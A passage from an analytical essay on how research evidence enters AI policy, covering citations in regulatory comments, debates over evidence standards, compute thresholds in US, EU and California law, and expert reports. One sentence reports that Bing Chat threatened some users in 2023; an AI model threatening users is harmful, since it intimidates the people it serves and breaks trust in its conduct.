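| Government body | 2.15 times | 5.57 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 1.13 times (not significant) |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 0.61 times |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and a university comment of the same length would have nearly ten. For citations of research articles, Tran and colleagues give the ratio of universities to businesses as 7.84 in their text and 8.16 in a chart, a small difference given the margin of error of 4.6 to 14.6. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, though they often represent the same firms, which may leave the legal argument to their associations.

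Tran and colleagues see little support here for the idea that comments alone produce information capture, in which companies gain influence over a regulator by supplying large amounts of complex information. But the results are weaker evidence against it than they seem. The theory is partly about volume, and the comparison holds length constant, so a firm that submitted very long comments would not stand out. A company's most useful information may also be unpublished. A developer that describes how its model behaved in an internal test may give the agency something no university could, without citing anything. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, neither of which requires a citation.

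The team's labels are also open to question. They call civil society organisations "honest brokers", Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen a decision-maker's range of options, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow it. The team based the labels largely on the amount and variety of evidence each group cited. But an organisation can cite research, laws and government reports all in support of a single option, and the team acknowledge that they did not record what the comments recommended.

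### Citing one's own work

Tran and colleagues found that companies and other commenters alike cite their own research. About 56 per cent of the 779 commenters they examined cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters made 54.8 per cent of the self-citations, or about 55 each. They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Some of them probably commented often and at length, but large differences between organisations remained after the team allowed for length and the total number of citations.

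Of the research works that universities cited, 40.3 per cent were their own, compared with 15.6 per cent for businesses. These figures contradict Tran and colleagues' statement in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Of the businesses' self-citations, 64 per cent were to preprints, compared with 39 per cent of the universities', so when a company cites its own research to a regulator, outside reviewers have often not yet approved it. The 64 per cent figure is based on only 117 self-citations, in an analysis the team calls exploratory.

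### The rise of preprints

Preprints made up 41.9 per cent of research citations in the comments (1,867 of 4,451), and this share did not differ significantly between types of commenter. Of the 921 distinct preprints cited, 401 later passed peer review, and some newer ones may still do so. In the older congressional data, preprints made up less than 2 per cent of the papers that only one party's committees cited. The two sets of documents differ in many ways, but a gap of more than twentyfold suggests that regulators reading about AI see far more unreviewed work than Congress used to.

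Tran and colleagues compare their figure with research by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne. They say this research found that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024. The similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence. A closely related paper, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), covers the same years but counts academic publications that contain the words "AI" and "policy". In the United States, the share of these publications that cited a preprint rose from 2.8 per cent in 2015 (3 of 108) to 37.8 per cent in 2024 (580 of 1,535).

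If Suh and Byrne used similar data, their figures describe what scholars who write about AI policy read, not what officials read. The units may also differ. In the related paper, a publication counts if it cites even one preprint among a hundred other references, whereas Tran and colleagues counted every research citation. On those definitions, 40 per cent would mean that the academic publications relied on preprints much less than the comments did.

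### Whether agencies act on the comments they cite

Tran and colleagues measured the supply of evidence but not its effect. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so they have no final text to check for an effect. Research on other American regulations gives some idea of what effect to expect.

In a 2026 study summarised by Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

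Agencies have a legal reason to cite objections they reject. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, quotes the US Supreme Court's statement that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". An agency that ignores an important objection may lose in court, so it is safer to cite the objection and explain what is wrong with it. A company that counts how often an agency has cited it may therefore be counting citations that reject its arguments.

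*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests for substantive changes.

Neither study quite measures influence. Suppose an agency proposes a safety test, companies ask it to drop the test, and a university's comment persuades the agency to keep it. The text stays the same, so the comment appears to have had no effect. An agency may also have planned a change before anyone asked for it. A citation to a comment reveals little about whether the research in it had any influence, since an official can cite a university's comment without opening any of the articles it refers to.

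### State AI committees and the research literature

Researchers can also compare the ideas in government documents with those in research, whether or not the documents cite anything. This can in principle detect conceptual use, which citation counts miss. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) did this for the committees that American states have set up to study AI. They found such committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports. They recorded the benefits and risks in each report, then compared the risks with the AI Risk Repository, a classification of AI risks compiled from the research literature.

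The reports covered both benefits and risks but gave more weight to the benefits. Their discussions of risk tended to be brief and general, and only partly matched the literature. Researchers emphasised that harm often depends on how a system interacts with the people and institutions around it, but the committees tended to treat each risk in isolation.

It is hard to tell from this how much research influenced the committees. A committee that named a risk found in the literature could have learned about it from the news, and a committee that left one out may have known about it but thought that a state government could do little about it. The repository also shows which risks researchers have discussed, not which have the best evidence. And the team was interested mainly in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, so a specialist in biological weapons would probably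 have found different gaps in the same reports.

### How much evidence an AI law should need

Legislators have to decide how much evidence about AI is enough to act on. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, he said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science, and he asked a group of experts for a report. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

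In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote these statements and argue that such a high bar would lead governments to neglect some risks, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure. It is fairly easy to test whether a model will insult an ethnic group, but much harder to detect subtler prejudice in how it describes people. The lack of data on a disaster that has never happened is also a poor reason to think it never will.

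Casper and colleagues also argue that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They place this quote beside ones from the letter to Newsom and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, with the topics removed, and ask readers to guess which is which.

It is a good trick, but it does not prove much. People ask for more evidence in similar words whether or not the danger is real, and tobacco and climate change are famous because the danger was real. A fair test would also include false alarms, where those who asked for more evidence were right.

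Casper and colleagues base their stronger argument on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with an AI system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work and often requires them to document it, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because documents and tests supply the missing evidence.

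They propose 15 goals of this kind:

- Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register their most advanced systems.
- Developers would document eight things: basic information about each system, their own risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, the computing power they use, and procedures for shutting a system down.
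- The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's.
- Other rules would require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and make developers report serious incidents.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had adopted nine of the 15 in full and five in part. They judged that Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, the one calling for a government institute.

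### Where the two sides agree

Some researchers who call for evidence-based policy do not want governments to wait for better evidence before acting. In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 co-authors published an article in *Science* that asks governments to base AI policy on evidence and to help produce it. In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview published by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Bommasani said the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He proposed that companies disclose more about how they reduce risk, and that governments encourage them to let outsiders test models before release. He also wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith, and more effort to work out what experts agree on.

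Almost all of this is compatible with Casper and colleagues' 15 goals, and Bommasani also acknowledged that people have used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticized an earlier article, which Bommasani and 16 others published in 2024. They said in it that the risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues called the article's recommendations too vague to use, and complained that it did not disclose five of its authors' ties to companies. The proposals in the *Science* article are more concrete.

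The remaining disagreement is narrower. Casper and colleagues want to require much of what Bommasani would encourage, and they worry more that a high standard for substantive laws will become an excuse for having no laws.

### The case for waiting

How sure legislators should be depends on what a law would cost and what it would prevent. If they count only the expected costs and benefits, a law is worth passing when the risk is at least this likely to be real:

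required probability = cost of the law ÷ harm it would prevent if the risk is real

Legislators should not apply the same standard of evidence to a ban on some type of model and to a reporting rule. Suppose the ban would cost $600 million in lost benefits and prevent $1 billion of harm if the risk is real. Legislators should be at least 60 per cent sure that the risk is real before they vote for it. If the reporting rule would cost $10 million and prevent $200 million of harm by alerting officials sooner, they would need to be only 5 per cent sure.

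The same reasoning favours delay when a law would be expensive and hard to repeal, better evidence will arrive soon, and any harm in the meantime would be small or reversible. AI changes quickly, so a detailed rule may soon regulate the wrong thing. One example is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of calculations used to train a model. Casper and colleagues concede that it can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but they defend it for process rules because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

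That defence works better for one registration form than for all 15 goals together. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures on the list, such as risk assessments. This is weak evidence about the burden on smaller companies that might also have to comply. Someone in government also has to read all the documents, and an agency without enough experts could collect them without understanding the risk any better.

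Critics also fear that the information from process rules will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. This is a good answer if officials judge evidence well, but American city and county staff gave a large effect nearly as much credit when it came from a focus group as from a randomised experiment. If legislators are similar, one alarming result from a badly designed capability evaluation could lead to a bad law. That risk is a stronger reason for independent reviewers and better tests than for keeping the results private.

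Tran and colleagues write that businesses' low citation rates conflict with their calls for evidence-based policy, and that these calls may be a delaying tactic. They cannot show this from their data because they did not record which companies made such calls or which wanted delay, and their business group includes all kinds of firms that commented on AI, not only those that develop it. They also did not judge the quality of the research or find out whether any official read it.

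The study is more useful for deciding what standard of evidence an agency should use. An agency that accepted only peer-reviewed research would have disregarded about two-fifths of the research citations in these comments, including citations to hundreds of preprints that later passed review. An agency that relied on comments for published research would get relatively little of it from businesses and would depend heavily on universities and civil society organisations, which usually cannot see a company's internal tests or try a model before release. This supports the case for the disclosure and outside testing that both Bommasani and Casper want.

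## Tracing how research ideas entered AI law

Statutes rarely cite papers, so counting citations reveals little about where a law's ideas came from. In historical tracing, an investigator instead follows one idea through dated papers, testimony, drafts and final texts. This method suits conceptual use, the slow change of outlook that Weiss called enlightenment, because it can cover many years and doesn't rely on officials to remember where they learned of an idea.

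### Five tests of influence

The political scientist Peter Haas set out much of the method for studying what he called epistemic communities, networks of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. In his *Introduction* to a 1992 journal issue on the subject, Haas described the research as straightforward but painstaking. The investigator identifies the network's members, reads their early publications and testimony to establish what they believed, traces their dealings with officials, and asks what else the government could credibly have done. Haas also wanted comparisons with countries where the experts were not active, and with the years before and after they were active.

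For a single idea, this comes down to five tests:

1. The idea appears in research before it appears in government.
2. Documents show a route by which it reached decision-makers, such as testimony or a commissioned report.
3. Decision-makers adopt the researchers' terms.
4. A legal text contains the idea.
5. Rival explanations turn out to be less convincing.

The fifth test, whether the idea made a difference to the law, is the hardest. An idea can pass the other four even if politicians already wanted the same law and found the research afterwards.

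The third test also needs care, because vocabulary can change between a draft and a law. In Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), Rishi Bommasani said that the term "foundation models", which he and his colleagues coined in 2021, became central to the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. The order did regulate "dual-use foundation models". The European Parliament also used the term in its 2023 draft, but the final Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". Someone relying on Bommasani's account would therefore think that the term had survived in the Act, while a search of the final text alone would miss the earlier borrowing.

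Economics offers an older example. In 2014 the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman argued that economists influence policy through their professional authority, the government posts they hold, and styles of reasoning that other people pick up from them. A 2015 summary of their work for Oxford University Press illustrates the influence of these styles of reasoning with cost-benefit analysis. When a government requires such an analysis for new regulations, the costs become much more visible, while effects that nobody can quantify may drop out of the debate, even if no economist takes part.

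In 1981, President Reagan ordered federal agencies to weigh costs against benefits, and the text of that order is easy to find. Economists supplied the method, but it is much less clear that they changed Reagan's mind, because he also wanted less regulation and a method that drew attention to its costs suited him.

### From scaling research to a White House order

A compute threshold rests on a similar style of reasoning, in which the size of a training run indicates how much attention a model deserves. A common rule of thumb for a language model's training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is:

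training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is slightly above the threshold in the EU AI Act (10²⁵, or 1 followed by 25 zeros) and well below the American one (10²⁶).

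The idea that a model's training compute matters came from research on scaling. By 2020, researchers had found that language models' prediction errors fall fairly regularly as training compute rises. Others tracked how quickly training compute was growing. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the growth at about fourfold a year since 2010.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 people from universities, think tanks and AI companies, shows the step from scaling research to law. They proposed safety standards, registration and enforcement for the most capable models, and discussed in an appendix how a law might define those models. One option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, "for example, 10^26 FLOP" (floating-point operations, the usual kind of arithmetic in training).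 Another was to cover only models expected to exceed the most capable ones already shown to be safe. They made no definite recommendation on the definition.

The paper first appeared in July 2023. On 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and report their security measures and safety test results.

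The general idea passes the first test, since researchers were discussing compute as a basis for regulation before the order. Whether the exact number passes is less certain. The wording about 10²⁶ appears in a November 2023 revision of the paper, just after the order, so it cannot by itself show that the researchers used the figure first.

The route is also poorly documented. Some of the paper's authors took government posts, which is one possible channel, but the order gives no source for its number. Only three months earlier, in July 2023, the White House had used a different definition when it announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Those commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market. Officials moved away from this workable alternative at about the time researchers were promoting compute, which suggests that the research may have influenced them.

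A rival explanation is that regulators already favor numerical thresholds. Heim and Koessler point out that the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency begins some risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Officials might have wanted a number without ever reading a paper on AI, but they would still have needed someone to tell them what to count, and scaling research is the obvious source for that. The research therefore probably shaped how officials thought about which models to regulate, though it remains unproven that *Frontier AI Regulation* in particular supplied the figure.

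### Why compute appealed to lawmakers

Most ways of judging a model's danger require a finished model, but companies can estimate training compute from their plans before they start, so a law can require good cybersecurity during training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds other reasons for governments to focus on compute: chips can be detected and counted, governments can deny people access to them, and few companies make them. Heim and Koessler also note that a cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

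The cost of compute also keeps most companies out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million and 10²⁵ about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A legislator could therefore tell university laboratories and small firms that a 10²⁶ threshold would not affect them. Hooker (2024) reported in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no model then in use met the American threshold and only a handful would meet the European one.

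This advantage fades as chips get cheaper and training runs get larger. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. One company may own several of these models, so the number of firms will be smaller. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expected it to capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

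### What the laws use

The American order lasted 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its number outlived it:

| Text | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Notify the government, report on security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | These duties began in August 2025 |
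| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million | Publish safety plans and reports, report serious incidents | Took effect January 2026 |

In Europe, a model that exceeds the compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

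Negotiators added the threshold to the Act during the final negotiations in December 2023, after the American order. The Parliament's draft from that June did not include it. European and American officials had access to the same research but chose thresholds that differed by a factor of ten, so the research cannot have settled the number. Hooker complained that neither government had justified its choice.

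Once one government has adopted a number, others can copy it without looking at the research. California's unsuccessful 2024 bill, SB 1047, used 10²⁶, and so did the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025 that the Trump administration dropped a few months later. Treating each of these as a separate case of research influencing policy would probably mean counting one event several times.

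### Does compute predict risk?

Hooker thinks thresholds of this kind are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Better data and training methods explain much of this, and neither counts as compute. Larger models do produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private data, but these problems already appear in models far below the thresholds.

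Her examples compare models from different years. Heim and Koessler make the narrower claim that a developer who uses less compute with the same method will get a less capable model. Both can be right, because compute may be a decent guide to which of this year's models are the most capable, even though a number fixed in 2023 becomes a worse guide every year.

Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to pick out a top percentile of new models, along with an index that combines several measures of performance. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which she had earlier co-written with 23 others, acknowledged that better algorithms would weaken a fixed threshold and suggested lowering it over time. The paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim, and Hooker's later essay is a reason not to treat such a group as if its members agreed. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities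 Twenty Years Later*, similarly found the literature unclear about which groups count as epistemic communities.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, which is above the American threshold. They still advised regulators to count only the main run, because later training usually used about 1 per cent as much compute and was impractical to track. SB 53 nevertheless counts the developer's later training, and the recitals of the EU AI Act recommend counting it. Developers have since put far more compute into those later stages, so the lawmakers' choice has held up better than Heim and Koessler's advice.

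Even a complete count of training compute would leave out the computing a model does while answering questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it if allowed to compute for longer, though gains may level off with older models. A threshold that included this computing would depend on how each person used the model, which nobody knows in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's output and may stay under the threshold.

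Heim and Koessler reply that compute should only be an initial filter, used to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models' capabilities should then determine which safeguards they need. They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, and conclude that it should trigger light duties, such as notification and testing, rather than burdensome ones.

Like Casper and colleagues' defence of thresholds for process rules, this argument addresses the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. It is weaker against the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because a model below the threshold is never examined more closely. The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly fixes this in Europe, but SB 53 gives no California official a similar power.

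Hooker and her critics all think that compute alone is inadequate and that thresholds need updating. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal analysis, also calls for an updating mechanism. Hooker and her critics disagree about whether a better measure could work before training begins. An index of performance needs a model to test, so a regulator can't use it to decide which training runs to watch.

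### A veto that resembled the research

Hooker's argument reached policymakers by at least one documented route. *The Limits of Thresholds*, published by Cohere, turned her essay into a primer for them. Hooker led the research laboratory at Cohere, which builds AI models and so has an interest in which ones the law covers.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage, and it would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

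Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Hooker had made a very similar argument two months earlier in an essay that mentioned California's legislation, but no public document shows that Newsom or his staff had read it. Companies, investors and members of Congress were also pressing him to veto the bill, and a technical objection is a convenient reason to give for a decision made under political pressure. The resemblance therefore fails the second test and does poorly on the fifth.

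A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold. He may have changed his mind about compute, but he could have signed the law without doing so because it mostly requires companies to publish and report information. This fits Heim and Koessler's advice to attach light duties to a crude measure, whether or not anyone in Sacramento had read their work.

### The working group's report and SB 53

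Three academics led the working group that Newsom asked for advice when he vetoed SB 1047: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They published a draft of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote his new bill in July, and Newsom signed it in September.

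The report neither supported nor opposed a particular bill, but its recommendations are specific enough to compare with the statute:

| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety and security practices and their tests before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Close |
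| Developers should disclose how they acquire training data | Nothing | None |
| Outsiders should assess the risks, with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith | Large developers must report how far outside evaluators took part, but need not use any, and researchers get no protection | Weak |
| Whistleblowers should have protection, and lawmakers should consider covering people other than employees | Protection for employees whose work concerns serious safety risks | Partial |
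| Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and members of the public can also report them | Close |
| Thresholds should usually combine compute with other measures, and the state should be able to update them | Compute plus revenue, with a yearly review by a state department that can recommend changes | Partial |

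SB 53 only partly matches the working group's views on thresholds. The group doubted that company size was a good general test, since a small company can build a powerful model, but the legislature added a revenue test that reserves most of the law's duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The yearly review is also limited to proposing changes, which the legislature would then have to pass.

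Lawmakers have been unusually open about what they took from the report. Wiener's office said the July amendments were based on the working group's recommendations. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature credits the group with sound principles for AI policy. Newsom also linked the law to the group's work when he signed it. People who study how research is used rarely have a legal text that names the experts.

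However, these statements are not neutral evidence. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last bill and then chosen the experts himself, so a bill that followed their advice was harder for him to veto. Wiener would have had good reason to credit the report even if he had found nothing new in it. Crediting it for that reason would be symbolic use, though the report could also have changed the bill's text.

The earlier drafts help to separate the two. SB 1047 and the first version of SB 53 both included whistleblower protections before the working group published anything, so the report cannot have caused them. Wiener added public safety frameworks and incident reporting in July, after the report, but SB 1047 had contained versions of both. Large AI companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks, which made that duty easier to accept. The clearest change between the two bills is that Wiener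 left out the attorney general's power to sue over unreasonable risk and the requirement to be able to shut a model down. The report's emphasis on transparency may have persuaded him to drop these, or the veto alone may have done so.

The audit requirement is a better test of the report's influence, because the report and the politics favored different outcomes. The July version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030. The final law dropped the requirement, although the working group had called for more outside scrutiny. If the experts' advice had been the main influence on the bill, we would expect the audit requirement to be among the last provisions cut.

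SB 53 passes the first four tests more clearly than the compute threshold does, because the research reached lawmakers through a commissioned report and the law credits it by name. On the fifth test, the most defensible conclusion is that the report helped lawmakers choose among measures they already knew about and gave them an agreed basis for negotiating. Apollonio and Bero's interviewees described roughly the same role for research in American states. The stronger claim that the experts designed the law is harder to defend.

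### The International AI Safety Report

The working group also drew on the International AI Safety Report to describe the risks of AI. Governments commissioned the report at a British summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs it. His team published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing.

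About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The British government provides the secretariat. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, and they do not require sources to be peer reviewed. The report does not recommend particular policies. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the first edition's writers judged sources by their originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations. This lets them use preprints, but readers have to trust their judgement.

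A yearly report can fall behind quickly, so the team issued two shorter updates in late 2025.

The 2026 edition, like the first, says officials face an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove useless or harmful and waiting may leave them unprepared. The first edition described two ways to ease the dilemma. A company or government can decide in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears, such as a model passing a test of dangerous skills. Or the government can require developers to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model. Both reduce how much officials have to predict, though someone still has to choose the tests and decide what counts as passing.

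Judged by the tests, the report has an excellent route to decision-makers but little documented effect. Governments asked for it, nominated advisers and received it at international summits. It summarises existing studies, so most of its ideas appeared in research first. SB 53 does not name it, and the EU adopted the AI Act before the first full edition came out. The best trace is indirect, through the California working group, which cited the report's account of the risks and is credited in SB 53. But SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic harm, as SB 1047 did before the report existed.

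The idea of marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds, shows how hard it is to credit such a report with influence. Bommasani writes that the first edition found high-level consensus that officials should assess openly released models in this way. But he and 25 co-authors had already promoted the idea in 2024, after a private workshop with the White House and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was preparing a federal report on open models. He told Stanford HAI that this work informed the NTIA's report, which did use the concept. An official who now talks about marginal risk could have got the idea from the safety report, the NTIA, the original paper or a lobbyist.

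### A proposal for scientific consensus

Bommasani argues that AI policy lacks an established way to form a scientific consensus. Many people produce evidence, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but that does not resolve their disagreements. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, try to form that consensus. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and he thinks no other venue has as much standing among AI scientists. He wrote the proposal before the United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI.

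He would start with three pilots:

- A standing working group would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track would publish surveys of scientists' views and analyses of conflicting evidence.
- Debates at the conference, with surveys before and afterwards, would show how far researchers agree.

Compute thresholds are one of his two examples of questions the conference might take up. The other is which evaluations are good enough for a law to rely on, since the EU AI Act requires tests that reflect "the state of the art" and scientists have not agreed on what that is.

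His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. IPCC authors discuss disagreements until they reach a position they can all accept, or use a standard scale of likelihoods to describe what remains uncertain. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. This makes it awkward for a government to dispute the summary later, since its own officials approved the wording. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor Bommasani's pilots would bind governments in this way.

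Bommasani expects some researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and others to object that AI scientists disagree too much. He answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first. He would leave out questions that depend mainly on ideology, such as whether governments should regulate AI at all. The conference's dependence on the AI industry for money, attendees and leaders is a more serious problem. He thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage it, but a statement about which companies a law should cover would be a hard first case.

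Seeking consensus can also obscure the possibilities that worry some scientists most. Critics of the IPCC have argued that it favours expected outcomes, which are easier to agree on, and plays down extreme ones. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that reported only what nearly everyone accepted might therefore be least useful on the dangers that led governments to adopt compute thresholds.

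## People who move between research and government

Officials may still have a question that a panel's report doesn't cover, and they may need an answer the same day. They can get one more easily if someone who understands the research works in their office. Governments therefore hire researchers or take them on loan. Occasionally, a researcher is elected to office.

### What a researcher knows that a paper leaves out

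Much of what a researcher brings to government is tacit knowledge. Someone who has run capability evaluations knows, for example, that a model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers set up the test badly. An experienced tester can often tell which from unpublished details.

The same experience helps in deciding which results to trust, something that city and county staff did badly in Spohn and colleagues' experiment.

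Researchers who work inside government bring contacts and can be on hand when a question comes up. *Stepping Up* (Morris and Tofts, 2025) evaluated a scheme run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, that places academics in British government teams as fellows for about a year. One official said that the team's fellow helped whenever senior colleagues asked, "Where's the evidence?" Another compared the fellow with a paid contractor. The fellow had a government email account, had access to the department's data and attended policy meetings, so the work stayed close to the problem the team was trying to solve.

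Working inside government also shows researchers obstacles they might never have guessed. One fellow couldn't read some systematic reviews because the department's firewall blocked the journals, even though the fellow had a valid university library account. Analysts there were getting papers through interns, academic friends and their own devices. The fellow helped design a survey about this, and answers from more than 200 analysts confirmed that the frustration was widespread. Some of these analysts couldn't open the articles, which is a different problem from the incentives and beliefs usually used to explain why officials ignore research.

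### Five ways to move

The routes into government differ mainly in who employs the person and where they expect to work next. A permanent hire depends on the government for pay and promotion, and may stay long enough to see a policy through. A researcher on secondment works in government temporarily and keeps a job to return to. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* gives the usual length of a secondment as three months to two years.

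A fellowship is a similar placement run as part of a scheme, in which fellows compete for places, receive some training and start as a group. A research council, charity or company often pays part of the cost, and some fellows have no employer to go back to. A part-time adviser keeps an outside job and comes in when officials want advice. Of these people, only a researcher who wins office has a vote, but they have to use it on many subjects they have never studied.

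Nobody has a reliable count of researchers on secondment to the British government, partly because schemes come and go. UKRI and one of its councils have awarded 111 policy fellowships in three rounds since 2021. Most departments have no scheme of their own. The Institute for Government found that one-off placements were more likely to have problems, because nobody had planned the work or had time to manage the researcher.

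### Do former academics use more research?

The broadest evidence comes from a survey of Australian state and federal public servants between 2011 and 2013, which Newman and colleagues supplemented with 126 interviews. Newman reported that officials who said they used academic research were more likely to have worked in a university.

Hiring more people from universities might not lead governments to use more research. People who already value research are more likely to take a university job, and they might have used just as much research without that experience. Departments may also give former academics the jobs that call for the most research. And because the survey relied on officials' own accounts, some of the gap between former academics and other officials could come from former academics being keener to say they use research.

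This selection problem affects nearly every study of people who move. A fair test would compare people who moved with similar people who wanted to but couldn't, and fellowship schemes could provide one cheaply. The pilot for the UKRI scheme, which the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) launched in 2021, had 96 applicants for 24 places. If the council had drawn lots among the applicants its interviewers judged suitable, those who lost the draw would have formed a control group.

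The evaluations of the British schemes talked to fellows and their hosts but did not follow the applicants who missed out. Choosing fellows at random from the applicants would not have worked for every placement, since two attracted 12 applicants each and three attracted only one. The idea is still reasonable, because Crowley and colleagues randomised both congressional offices and researchers in their trial.

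Host departments also select themselves. A department that asks for a fellow and pays half the cost probably already wanted research, so if its policies later draw on more research than another department's, the fellow may have had little to do with it.

### What British policy fellows achieved

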